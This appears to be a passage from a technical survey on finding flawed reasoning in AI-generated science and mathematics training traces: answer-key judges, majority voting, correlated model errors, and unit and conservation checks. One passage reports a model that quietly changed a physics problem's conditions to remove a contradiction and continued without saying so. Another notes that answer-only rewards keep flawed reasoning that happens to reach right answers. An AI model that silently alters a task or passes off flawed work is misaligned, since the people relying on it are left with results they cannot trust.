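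Comparing final answers is enough to produce most of this pattern. A program that flags a trace only when its answer differs from the key would catch 83 of the 107 traces with errors and pass all 130 sound ones. The average of those two rates is 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the judges with the key. But the program would miss all 24 traces that contain errors and still reach the right answer. On right-answer traces alone, the key led the judges to pass more of the sound traces but also more of the flawed ones, so their average rose only from 0.59 to 0.60. Giving such a judge the key therefore helps little once an answer filter has removed the wrong-answer traces.

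A wrong key makes judges miss more errors. Seven of the judges received wrong-answer traces together with each trace's own false answer, again described as known to be correct. They flagged a share of traces 39 points lower than with no key. Judges passed the trace when given the false key in 98 of the 177 cases where they had located the first error exactly without a key. The same thing can happen in a real dataset when a teacher model makes the same mistake as the key.

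The reverse swap, which paired a sound trace with a wrong answer key, had just as strong an effect. The share of traces the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags were for a step in the middle of the solution where the reference labels show no error. A developer who read only the judges' comments might conclude that the traces were wrong and the key was right.

A full reference solution may help a judge more than the final answer alone. Lu and colleagues gave judges about 30,000 responses to questions with images, all of which had the right final answer but were flawed. A judge with 32 billion parameters caught 46% of them with no reference, 50% with the final answer and 82% with a full solution. The 82% figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the responses from those the same model had rejected when given the full solution. That selection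 does not explain the small gain from the final answer alone, a finding that agrees with the physics result.

### Flawed attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a flawed attempt that reaches the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models attempt mathematics problems and used Qwen3-32B to check the attempts that reached the right answer. It flagged 20 to 40% of them as flawed, depending on which model wrote them. The share was highest on problems that a model seldom solved.

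The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on these problems with an ordinary reward based on the final answer. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that contained flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often, and so earns the reward more often, but in this run that advantage was too small to change the proportion.

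The FAPO method gives a sound right answer a reward of 1, a flawed right answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If a share $\alpha$ of the attempts is sound and a share $\beta$ is wrong, the average reward is $\alpha - \beta$. A flawed right answer therefore scores above average while wrong attempts outnumber sound ones, and below average once sound attempts outnumber wrong ones. This lets the model use lucky shortcuts on problems it cannot yet solve, and discourages them later in training.

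The table compares versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, each trained with a different reward. AIME is an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Flawed share, ordinary reward | Flawed share, FAPO | Human check of 20 right answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 flawed, then 2 |
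| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 flawed, then 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 flawed, then 7 |

The model's scores on the three tests also rose, by two to four points. Qwen3-32B measured the flawed shares and had also labelled the data for the smaller judge that set the rewards, so the student may partly have learned to satisfy that family of judges. The human counts show the same trend but are too small to rule this out. They do support the large gap in flawed reasoning between multiple-choice science and worked mathematics. Under the ordinary reward, about half of the right answers on GPQA-Diamond had flawed reasoning, so science datasets that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions may have the same problem.

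### Why the rates differ

Lu and colleagues report that 8.9% of the responses in one pass through their training data, about 20,600 of 230,000, had a right answer but flawed reasoning. Their judge accepted about 112,000 others. If those were the only other responses with right answers, about 15% of the responses with right answers had flawed reasoning.

| Study | Problems | What counts as a flaw | Who decides | Flawed share of right answers |
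|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull and colleagues | Engineering exam problems | A displayed calculation with a wrong result | A program | 0.6 to 23.2%, by model |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Very hard physics | Any false claim | Physicists and models | 15.6% |
| Ding and colleagues | Competition mathematics | An invalid step, a guess or a jump | Qwen3-32B | 20 to 40%, by model |
| Lu and colleagues | Questions about images | Flawed reasoning or an invented detail | Two models with a full solution | About 15% |

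A problem's difficulty matters mainly relative to the model's ability. The physics questions are much harder than the mathematics problems, but the three frontier models that answered them got 65% right. The mathematics rates come from older and mostly smaller models. When a model rarely finds a sound solution, lucky attempts make up more of its right answers, which fits the pattern Ding and colleagues found across problems.

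The definitions only partly overlap. A trace that reaches its conclusion without justification counts as flawed in the mathematics study, but in the physics study it counts as sound unless it contains a false claim. The engineering program flags 0.95300 in place of 0.95263 but does not flag R = P/A.

Some judges also overcount errors, while others undercount them. On a test set with human labels, Qwen3-32B found 91% of flawed solutions, and 85% of its flags were right. If those figures carried over to the mathematics attempts, a measured error rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 28%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, found 98%, but nearly a third of its flags were false, often for trivial issues such as an unsimplified fraction. The engineering program rarely raises false alarms but misses most flawed steps, so its rates are closer to a minimum. For science traces from a strong teacher,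 the physics study is the best guide, because people checked most of the steps and its definition of an error covers more than arithmetic.

### Do harmless slips count?

These rates may exaggerate the problem if a slip that leaves the answer unchanged does no harm. In the physics study, only two of the 24 flawed traces, those about the characteristic values and the violin, lacked a valid argument for their answer. In eight others, the error was in an approach that the model abandoned or a claim that it later repaired. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had slips in numbers or algebra on which the answer did not depend. Counting only the traces that lacked a valid argument lowers the rate from 15.6% to 1.3% of right-answer traces.

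But whether a slip is harmless depends on the question, as the stone's time of flight and the work in the gas problem show. A student model that learns a wrong step can repeat it in problems where it changes the answer.

This argument is stronger for a misstated formula or a wrong sign convention than for a wrong fourth decimal, because the student could apply the formula or convention to other problems. Errors that the trace later corrects are harder to classify, because they train the student both to make the mistake and to notice it. Ding and colleagues treat heavy reliance on self-correction as a flaw once a model can solve a problem directly, and their method led to shorter attempts. But removing every trace with a corrected error would also remove the examples of how to recover from one.

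A sensible filter would therefore discard traces containing a false rule that could be reused on other problems, and tolerate most rounding slips. But the available tools are better at finding arithmetic errors than false rules. A program can recalculate the arithmetic with little compute and few false alarms, but it cannot detect misstated rules, and most language models miss them too.

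## What happens when there is no trusted answer to check against?

Filtering traces by their final answers requires a trusted answer key, which a newly generated question may not have. Suppose a model has just written the gas problem and no person has solved it. A developer can have a teacher model solve it several times and use the most frequent answer as the key, which is called a majority vote. The developer can also have a second model solve it, and keep the problem only if both models answer 2.0 kJ. A third option is to have models write programs that calculate the answer, and compare their outputs.

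All of these methods treat agreement as a sign of correctness. A problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models whose errors are independent should rarely give the same wrong answer. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong answers, they will agree on the right answer for 64% of problems and on a wrong one for 0.4%, so about 0.6% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. But if the two models always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every problem, and 20% of those answers will be wrong, the same as with one model.

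### How a vote can favour a wrong answer

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for a majority vote. If each of $N$ attempts, with $N$ odd, independently reaches the right answer with probability $p$, the chance that more than half of them do is

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

When $p$ is above 0.5, this approaches 1 as the number of votes grows. The same formula applies to a wrong answer, however. Suppose a teacher mixes up the two conventions for work and answers 8.0 kJ in 60% of its attempts. The chance that at least three of five attempts give 8.0 kJ is

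$$10 \times 0.6^3 \times 0.4^2 + 5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.68$$

A single attempt would have produced the wrong key with probability 0.60, and voting makes a wrong key more likely. The probability rises to 0.85 with 25 votes and to 0.98 with 101.

A wrong answer can also win with less than half the votes. If the teacher wrongly answers 8.0 kJ 40% of the time, answers 2.0 kJ 30% of the time, and scatters the rest, a vote over many samples will nearly always choose 8.0 kJ. Voting therefore works best when wrong answers scatter. But when Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled problems repeatedly in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer each time on some of them.

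Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. Voting raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But the vote was less likely to be right than a single attempt on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because a few questions gained a lot, up to 70 percentage points. If Qwen's votes had been used as an answer key, the key would have been wrong on 63% of the questions.

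Keeping only the questions on which most attempts agree does not reliably remove wrong answers. For Qwen, at least three quarters of the attempts agreed on 59 questions, and the agreed answer was right for 52.5% of those questions. That is better than 36.9%, but nearly half of the keys would still be wrong. The filter did not help with Llama, whose high-agreement answers were right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than its low-agreement answers and close to the 25% expected from guessing.

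This test was hard for voting because the models were weak and the wrong options were designed to be tempting. The remedy does better with a stronger model. *MILES* (2026) reports that, on every benchmark tried, GPT-4.1-mini's answers were more accurate when its attempts largely agreed than its majority votes were over the full set.

Still, strong models also repeat their mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models were right about 90% of the time, but 60% of their errors were on questions where their answers stayed consistent across different wordings (a consistency score of at least 0.8). Discarding answers that scored below 0.8 would therefore remove only 40% of the errors.

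Some developers use the majority vote among a model's attempts as the answer key in reinforcement learning. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a wrong key can reinforce itself. A wrong answer wins the vote, training rewards the attempts that gave it, and the model then gives it more often. If training raises the share of attempts that answer 8.0 kJ from 60% to 70%, the chance that a vote of five adopts it rises from 0.68 to 0.84. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that models trained on their own votes can improve at first and then collapse. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) filters questions by the ratio of votes between the two most common answers, which addresses close votes but would let through a wrong answer that wins easily.

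### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model can correct the first model's recurring errors only if it tends to make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

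Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for anyone building a dataset, because they would naturally choose two of the best available models to write and check the answer keys.

Part of the agreement may come from errors in the tests. If a test's answer key is wrong, two models that give the same right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and accurate models would do this most often. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On some of these, every model chose the same option. The cause could be a shared misconception or a wrong key, and it is impossible to tell which from the models' answers alone.

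Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This raised the scores of models less accurate than the model that supplied the key, because their wrong answers often matched the key's. More accurate models scored lower because they lost marks for correct answers wherever the key was wrong. Similarly, if a dataset takes its keys from a strong model and its traces from a weaker teacher, some of the teacher's wrong traces will pass because the key contains the same mistake.

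Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* that voting across models from different companies may help little on the hardest questions. They wrote 1,125 questions based on research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each from a different company. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across tasks was above 0.8. This shows that the models tended to score low on the same tasks, but not that they gave the same wrong answers. However, on 22 questions about making metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, all four models made the same mistake four times.

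*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 GPQA questions wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 questions and chose the same wrong option on six of them, compared with about three expected by chance. The difference could be luck with so few questions, but the two smaller Claude models shared errors with GPT-4.1 significantly more often than chance would predict.

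Adding many more models to a vote does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. The vote missed many of those answers because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

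There is also evidence in favour of a second model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) looked at questions to which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. This seems to contradict the figures from Kim and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all of Qwen's repeated errors, including questions that Llama answered correctly. The chance that a second model confirms a wrong key depends on both quantities:

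$$P(\text{confirms}) = P(\text{second model wrong}) \times P(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

If the second model is wrong on 30% of the problems with wrong keys, and 42% of its wrong answers match the key, it will confirm about 13% of the wrong keys and expose the rest. On harder problems, it might be wrong 70% of the time, and if 60% of those wrong answers matched the key, it would confirm 42% of the wrong keys. A second model is therefore well worth having for problems it can usually solve, but it is much less useful for the harder problems, where a developer needs it most.

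Most of these figures come from multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong options. Two models that both get a numerical problem wrong are more likely to give different answers, at least when their errors are arithmetic slips in random places. They are much less likely to differ if both use the same wrong sign convention. In the gas problem, any model that mistakenly adds the work gets 8.0 kJ.

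### Comparing the outputs of programs

A program does not make arithmetic slips, and it can compute the answer to many versions of a question. A model could write the solution to the gas problem as a function of the heat, the pressure and the two volumes, and a developer could run two such functions on five sets of inputs. Q − PΔV and Q + PΔV give different results whenever the volume changes, so comparing the outputs would reveal a sign error in one function. But if both functions contain the error, they will agree on every input.

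Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, compared programs with other ways of correcting a majority vote. Three open models answered 150 competition mathematics problems 16 times each, and the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers to each problem and replaced the vote if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer.

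| Source of the eight new answers | Number that had to agree | Wrong votes corrected, per 100 | Right votes spoiled, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by the same model | 5 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| Programs by the same model | 6 | 2.59 | 0 |

Written solutions by the same model rarely changed the vote because they usually gave the same answer. Solutions by a more accurate model corrected up to nine votes per 100, but combining the two models showed no clear advantage over the more accurate model's own vote. The simplest way for a developer to improve vote-based answer keys may therefore be to have a more accurate model do the voting.

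When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the original 16 answers only 43% of the time, so a better method of choosing among them could not have fixed most of the wrong votes.

Liao and colleagues use programs to weight the votes. A language model translates each solution's calculations into Python, and if the output matches the solution's final answer, the solution counts as more than one vote. Suppose three of five solutions to the gas problem say 8.0 kJ and two say 2.0 kJ. If only the two correct solutions pass the check and each counts double, 2.0 kJ wins by four votes to three. Using the winners of weighted votes, instead of plain votes, as answer keys in reinforcement learning raised a small mathematics model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8%.

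In that example, the check helps only if the wrong solutions fail it. But a faithful translation of "ΔU = 5.0 + 3.0" prints 8.0, which matches the solution's answer, so the wrong solutions would earn the extra weight too. The check is good at catching slips between an equation and its result, which are common in contest mathematics, but it is less effective at catching a wrong equation.

An answer key is much safer when a program generates the problem as well as the answer, as with the engineering templates in the previous section. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a system for training models on questions about video, takes its keys from executed programs. If it had used majority votes instead, the key would have been wrong for 52.5% of 7,420 groups of answers. But this works only for questions that someone knows how to write as a program.

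### How many wrong traces does a wrong key let in?

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 problems with one trace each, 5% have a wrong key. On the 9,500 problems with a right key, the teacher succeeds 70% of the time and the answer checker makes no mistakes, so the checker keeps 6,650 right traces. The number of traces it keeps from the other 500 problems depends on how often the teacher's answer matches the wrong key.

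If 10% of the traces checked against wrong keys match them, the checker keeps 50 wrong traces, or 0.75% of the 6,700 it keeps in all. That is far below the share of wrong keys, so the filter has done well. But if the teacher also wrote the keys, it may well repeat the same mistakes in its traces. If 60% match, the checker keeps 300 wrong traces, or 4.3% of 6,950.

In general, if a share $w$ of the keys is wrong, $m$ is the share of traces on those problems that match the wrong key, and $p$ is the success rate on the other problems, the wrong share of the kept set is

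$$\frac{wm}{wm + (1-w)p}$$

When $m$ equals $p$, this is $w$, and filtering does not reduce the effect of the wrong keys. When $m$ is larger than $p$, the kept set has a larger share of wrong answers than the keys do. That can easily happen on hard problems, as the last row of the table shows.

| Success rate where the key is right | Traces that match a wrong key | Right traces kept | Wrong traces kept | Wrong share |
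|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 6,650 | 50 | 0.75% |
| 70% | 60% | 6,650 | 300 | 4.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 1,900 | 50 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 60% | 1,900 | 300 | 13.6% |

A majority-vote key tends to produce a high $m$, because the key is the teacher's own most frequent answer. The checker also discards every correct trace on problems with wrong keys. If the teacher solves 70% of those problems too, the checker discards 350 correct traces.

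Sampling more traces per problem can raise the wrong share if the developer keeps only one accepted trace for each. With five attempts, a problem with a right key stays in the dataset 99.8% of the time, while a problem with a wrong key that matches 10% of traces stays 41% of the time, up from 10% with one attempt. The wrong share rises from 0.75% to 2.1%.

Requiring at least two of the five traces to match the key would reduce it to 0.4%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and all the problems are equally hard. In a real dataset, the stricter rule would also remove hard problems with correct keys. The rule would hardly help where the teacher repeats the key's mistakes, because with a 60% match rate, 4.7% of the kept traces would still be wrong.

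### A case in quantum field theory

Woodward and colleagues built a quantum field theory dataset that relied on agreement between models at nearly every stage. Gemini models generated 4,602 problems at three levels of difficulty, each with a reference solution. Early in the project, automatic flagging and human review found ambiguous statements or wrong reference solutions in fewer than 5% of the problems by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team then added the checks described below.

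Models write each result as a Python function so that answers can be compared. The grader runs this function and the reference function on the same inputs, usually five sets and up to ten for hard problems, and accepts the answer if every pair of outputs differs by at most 10⁻⁶. Early test inputs were drawn at random and often described physically impossible situations, so the generating model now chooses inputs within the physical range.

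A wrong formula is very unlikely to match the reference on several inputs by chance, so this is a much stronger test than comparing single numbers. It is less reliable for very small quantities because the tolerance is absolute. If the right output is 3 × 10⁻⁷, the grader would also accept −3 × 10⁻⁷, since the two differ by 6 × 10⁻⁷. Woodward and colleagues changed the tolerance for fewer than 0.1% of cases and do not report how many outputs are this small.

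Code comparison also requires both solutions to use the same conventions, such as those for the metric and the normalisation of Fourier transforms. The generating model therefore added a note on conventions to the problem statement where needed.

In a small number of problems, this note gave away the solution method. Woodward and colleagues noticed only after training a model on the data with reinforcement learning. When they corrected the notes in the validation problems, the score fell from about 60% to 54%. The answer keys to those problems may all have been right, so comparing answers would not have revealed the fault. They recommend that future datasets use one list of conventions for all problems.

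Each problem then had to get the top grade on every criterion when frontier models graded it, and it also had to pass the GPT-5 check.

| Difficulty | Generated | Passed grading | Failed grading | Also passed GPT-5's check | Failed GPT-5's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,452 | 1,350 | 7.0% | 1,106 | 18.1% |
| Medium | 1,650 | 1,441 | 12.7% | 1,092 | 24.2% |
| Hard | 1,500 | 908 | 39.5% | 631 | 30.5% |

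The jump to about 40% at the grading stage probably overstates how much worse the hard problems were. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the easy and medium problems and graded them once. The hard problems needed top grades in three gradings, two by GPT-5 and one by Gemini 3 Pro, and the graders also judged the quality of the test inputs. A model is likely to miss its own mistakes when it grades its own work, and no other model checked the easy and medium problems until GPT-5 attempted them.

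Giving GPT-5 two extra attempts at each hard problem made the check less likely to reject good problems, but also more likely to accept a wrong answer key because GPT-5 had reproduced it. That risk is somewhat lower because each hard problem contains two to five tasks. The whole check cost about $1,000 for 3,699 problems, or 27 cents each, far less than paying a physicist to solve them.

A failed check does not prove that the answer key is wrong. GPT-5 may have made a mistake, or its code may have crashed. In one case the reference code was incomplete and worked for only some of the test inputs, so the grader rejected other models' answers that handled all of them. Most of the rejected problems were probably sound. If 5% of the 1,350 easy problems that passed grading were faulty, that would be about 68 problems. GPT-5 failed on 244, so even if it failed on every faulty problem, at least 176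 of the 244 (72%) would be sound.

Woodward and colleagues accept this loss, since a problem that GPT-5 cannot solve is probably too hard for the small models they train. The loss would matter more to a developer training a frontier model, because the discarded problems include the hardest ones with correct answer keys.

A key that passes the check can still be wrong. If GPT-5 confirmed 13% of the 68 faulty problems, as in the earlier example, about nine would remain among the 1,106 that survived, or 0.8%. If it confirmed 60%, 41 would remain, or 3.7%. Woodward and colleagues assume that Gemini and GPT-5 rarely make the same mistake, but did not measure how often this happens in this field. They report that the grader or the reference code failed in only 91 of 140,058 graded attempts, but that count covers only technical failures. It would not include a reference function that runs without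 error and returns the wrong sign.

The traces for supervised fine-tuning came from three other models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from OpenAI. Since none of them wrote the answer keys, a trace with a wrong answer could pass only by repeating another model's mistake, so the match rate should be closer to 10% than to 60%. Woodward and colleagues later found a few faulty problems, almost all written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and corrected or deleted them. They acknowledge that others probably remain.

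## How can an error inside a trace be found?

When a slip leaves the final answer unchanged, or the answer key contains the same slip, the only way to find it is to examine the steps. A program can redo the calculations, check the units or test the solution against a physical law. A model can judge the steps, and researchers can look for signs of an error in a network's internal activity.

### Redoing the arithmetic and the algebra

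A program can recalculate the arithmetic shown in a trace. If a trace for the gas problem contains the line "200 × 0.015 = 2.4", the program gets 3.0 and flags the line. It accepts "5.0 + 3.0 = 8.0" because the sum is right, even though the trace should have subtracted. It also accepts a wrong law applied consistently, because each number follows correctly from the ones before. The engineering program described earlier, which found 43% of the flawed steps in traces with right answers, works this way.

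Symbolic algebra extends the check to formulas. A computer algebra program subtracts one expression from another and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. This would have caught the error Qwen2.5-VL-72B made when it wrote 27 instead of 21 while simplifying an expression for heat. But the program only tests whether one line follows from another. If a trace starts from ΔU = Q + W and rearranges it to Q = ΔU − W, the algebra is valid even if W is the work done by the gas, which would make the sign of W wrong. To find that error, the program needs a stored copy of the law and must be told whether W in the trace means work done by the gas or on it.

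### Checking dimensions, prefixes and copied values

In a valid equation, both sides have the same dimension, meaning they measure the same kind of quantity. Work passes this test because pressure times volume is an energy:

$$\text{Pa} \cdot \text{m}^3 = \frac{\text{N}}{\text{m}^2} \cdot \text{m}^3 = \text{N} \cdot \text{m} = \text{J}$$

*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) points out that matching units are necessary but not sufficient for an equation to be correct, and that a unit check can't detect errors in factors without a unit, such as 4π. The check also doesn't detect a missing ½ in the formula for kinetic energy. Nor does it detect sign errors, because 5.0 kJ + 3.0 kJ and 5.0 kJ − 3.0 kJ both have units of energy.

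A unit check finds a prefix slip only if the program compares scale as well as dimension. Pascals and kilopascals have the same dimension, so "200 kPa × 0.015 m³ = 3.0 J" passes a check of dimensions alone. A program that also tracks scale gets 3.0 kJ and flags the line. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) describes a tool that makes a similar distinction for partial differential equations, which many physical simulations solve. The tool reports terms with different dimensions as a severe modelling error. If only the scale factors differ, it reports that separately and leaves the user to decide what to do.

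Even a full unit check misses a value copied wrongly from the question. If a trace starts with a miscopied pressure of 200 Pa, the calculation 200 Pa × 0.015 m³ = 3.0 J is still correct. Finding the error requires comparing the trace with the question.

Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, built a program that makes this kind of comparison for another purpose. The UnitGraph Verifier checks a one-sentence summary of a scientific finding against the source sentence. It extracts the numbers and units from both, pairs them up and converts them. If the dimensions differ, it reports a unit error. If a value $q_s$ in the summary differs from the source value $q_e$ by a factor of ten or more, it reports a scale error:

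$$\left|\log_{10}\frac{q_s}{q_e}\right| \ge 1$$

A developer could give the program the question as the source and the trace's list of known values as the summary. The program would then flag 200 Pa written in place of 200 kPa, but it would miss 300 kPa because that value is wrong by less than a factor of ten.

The UnitGraph Verifier uses fixed rules instead of a language model and is not very accurate. On 1,500 sentence pairs, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.62 for unit errors and 0.61 for scale errors, compared with 0.98 and 0.96 for GPT-5.5. The verifier also accepted only 48% of 181 correct summaries that restated a quantity in an equivalent form, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C. Converting units is simple for a program, so most of these failures probably come from extracting and pairing quantities in ordinary text.

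### Conservation laws, limiting cases and altered problems

Conservation of energy can expose a sign slip that a unit check misses. In the trace that ends in 8.0 kJ, the rise in internal energy and the work add up to 11.0 kJ, but only 5.0 kJ of heat went in.

The formula can be tested in a limiting case where the right behaviour is obvious. A gas that expands without taking in heat must lose internal energy, but ΔU = Q + W, with W as the work done by the gas, gives a gain of 3.0 kJ. A program can also change an input slightly and check how the output changes. Raising the pressure by 10% should lower ΔU from 2.0 to 1.7 kJ, but with the faulty formula ΔU rises from 8.0 to 8.3 kJ.

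*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) uses tests like these as rewards in reinforcement learning to reduce "modeling drift", in which the model reasons about a different physical situation from the one in the question. A Chinese news article about the research, 科技行者's *当AI做物理题时，它悄悄改了题目* ("When AI does physics problems, it quietly changes the question", 2026), gives an example. A spring pushes a charged ball along a level track and into an electric field. The model placed the end of the level track lower than its start, then calculated a negative value for the square of the ball's final speed, which is impossible. It set the electric field to zero, which removed the contradiction, and continued without going back to find the mistake. After such a change, every line can still pass arithmetic and unit checks.

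One training method has the model write its setup separately from its solution. One of the rewards compares the setup with the laws, variables and assumptions that the problem involves. A second language model extracts these items from the setup, and a fixed rule scores them. According to 科技行者, replacing the extracting model with a weaker one lowered performance by less than one percentage point. When the researchers instead had a model judge whole solutions, the same replacement lowered performance by nearly three points.

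The other reward tests the solution, which the model writes as pseudocode and another model translates into Python. A checker tests whether the conservation laws hold, the intermediate values agree with the final answer, and the output responds correctly to a changed input. For example, if a speed should be proportional to the square root of a radius, a 10% larger radius should raise the speed by 4.9%. The tests come from a library of 147 templates for physical laws, which the researchers matched to the problems before training.

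These tests can also reject correct work. In a gas-cycle problem, the model counted work done *on* the gas as positive, while the checker counted work done *by* the gas as positive. The solution failed four of the nine tests, although all its final answers were right. A developer could avoid this by stating the sign convention in the question.

### Seven slips in the gas problem

The table shows which of six checks would find each of seven slips. The stored laws are ΔU = Q − W and W = PΔV, where W is the work done by the gas. The energy balance uses the heat from the question and the trace's values for W and ΔU. The limiting case sets the heat to zero and tests whether the gas loses internal energy. A dash means the trace passes the check.

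| Slip | Answer | Arithmetic | Dimensions | Units with scale | Stored laws | Energy balance | No-heat limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 200 × 0.015 as 2.4 | 2.6 kJ | Found | – | – | – | – | – |
| Divides the pressure by the volume change | About −13,300 kJ | – | Found | Found | Found | – | – |
| Writes 200 kPa × 0.015 m³ = 3.0 J | 5.0 kJ | – | – | Found | – | – | – |
| Copies the pressure as 200 Pa | 5.0 kJ | – | – | – | – | – | – |
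| Adds the work to the heat | 8.0 kJ | – | – | – | Found | Found | Found |
| Assumes that no heat enters, so ΔU = −W | −3.0 kJ | – | – | – | Found | Found | – |
| Gives W as −3.0 kJ and adds it | 2.0 kJ | – | – | – | Found | Found | – |

All six checks miss the miscopied pressure. The energy balance misses the arithmetic slip because the trace uses the wrong value for the work consistently, so 2.6 + 2.4 still equals 5.0. Whether a limiting case reveals the formula error depends on the case chosen. With no heat transfer, ΔU = −W is correct, so the check misses the error. At fixed volume, the gas does no work, so the formula gives zero when ΔU should be 5.0 kJ.

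### Combining a program with a process reward model

A process reward model is trained to score the individual steps of a trace. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with a program that checks arithmetic and units, so that the model's scoring can focus on whether a step makes sense in the problem.

The solving model writes each step in a fixed format that the program can read. Each step includes an operation, references to the quantities it uses, and the result with its unit. The library has 128 calculations, from multiplication to the ideal gas law, and 15 logical operations, such as substituting one equation into another. Before solving begins, a small model extracts the known quantities from the question, getting all of them right in 95.2% of cases. Later steps refer to this list instead of copying from it, so the solving model cannot miscopy 200 kPa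 as 200 Pa, although the extracting model still could.

The program carries out each operation and compares its result $v$ with the model's result $\hat{v}$. The step passes if the units match and

$$\frac{|v - \hat{v}|}{\max(|v|, \epsilon)} < \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-5}$$

This tolerance is far stricter than the roughly 1% that answer checkers usually allow. A step that rounds ⅓ to 0.333 is off by 0.1% and fails, so the same setting would reject many correct steps in ordinary traces, which contain rounded intermediate values.

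The program checks units with Pint, a Python library that can treat a joule and a kg·m²/s² as equivalent. But the formula compares numbers and units separately, and Zi and colleagues describe the unit test as matching "unit classes". Unless the program first converts both results to the same unit, it could accept 3.0 J as a match for 3.0 kPa·m³, which is a thousand times larger.

A step can pass these tests and still be wrong. In an example from the study, a question asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, which is 9 J. A step that calculates the momentum instead, 6 kg·m/s, passes because the multiplication and the unit are both right. Checking whether the result is an energy would expose this mistake. The same check would miss a step that wrongly adds the work to the heat, which also passes the tests, because the sum is still an energy.

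The process reward model has to catch such steps. To train it, the researchers took 140,000 correct steps and had GPT-5.2 propose a plausible change to each. It could replace the formula, or swap in a variable with the same unit, such as the initial velocity for the final one. A program recalculated the result so that the altered step would pass the checks. Training then pushed the score $R$ of each correct step $s^+$ above that of its altered version $s^-$ by at least 0.5, using the loss

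$$\max\big(0,\; 0.5 - (R(s^+) - R(s^-))\big)$$

The system's main test was ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step or found none. If $a$ is a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and $b$ its accuracy on those without, its score, also called F1, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The process reward model scored 68.8 alone and 74.2 with the program. The best existing process reward model in the comparison scored 73.5, so the combined system's lead is small. On science questions, adding the program improved the average result by 3.6 points.

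Ordinary Python code offers less protection than the fixed format. On 100 longer mathematics problems, a solver that wrote Python ran flawed logic without triggering an error 21% of the time, compared with 5% with the fixed format.

Zi and colleagues state that a solution can pass the program and still be scientifically wrong. They also expect the fixed format to handle poorly the unstated assumptions in real engineering questions, and they note that the library takes work to build and maintain.

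### A reward for recognisable units

*Physics-R1* compares two rewards. One gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other adds partial credit, including 0.15 for units. To get the credit for units, a solution must contain at least one unit, and a program must recognise every unit it finds. The program recognises only 32 unit names and does not test whether a unit suits the quantity. A gas trace that ends in 8.0 kJ can therefore get the credit, and so can one that gives the work in pascals.

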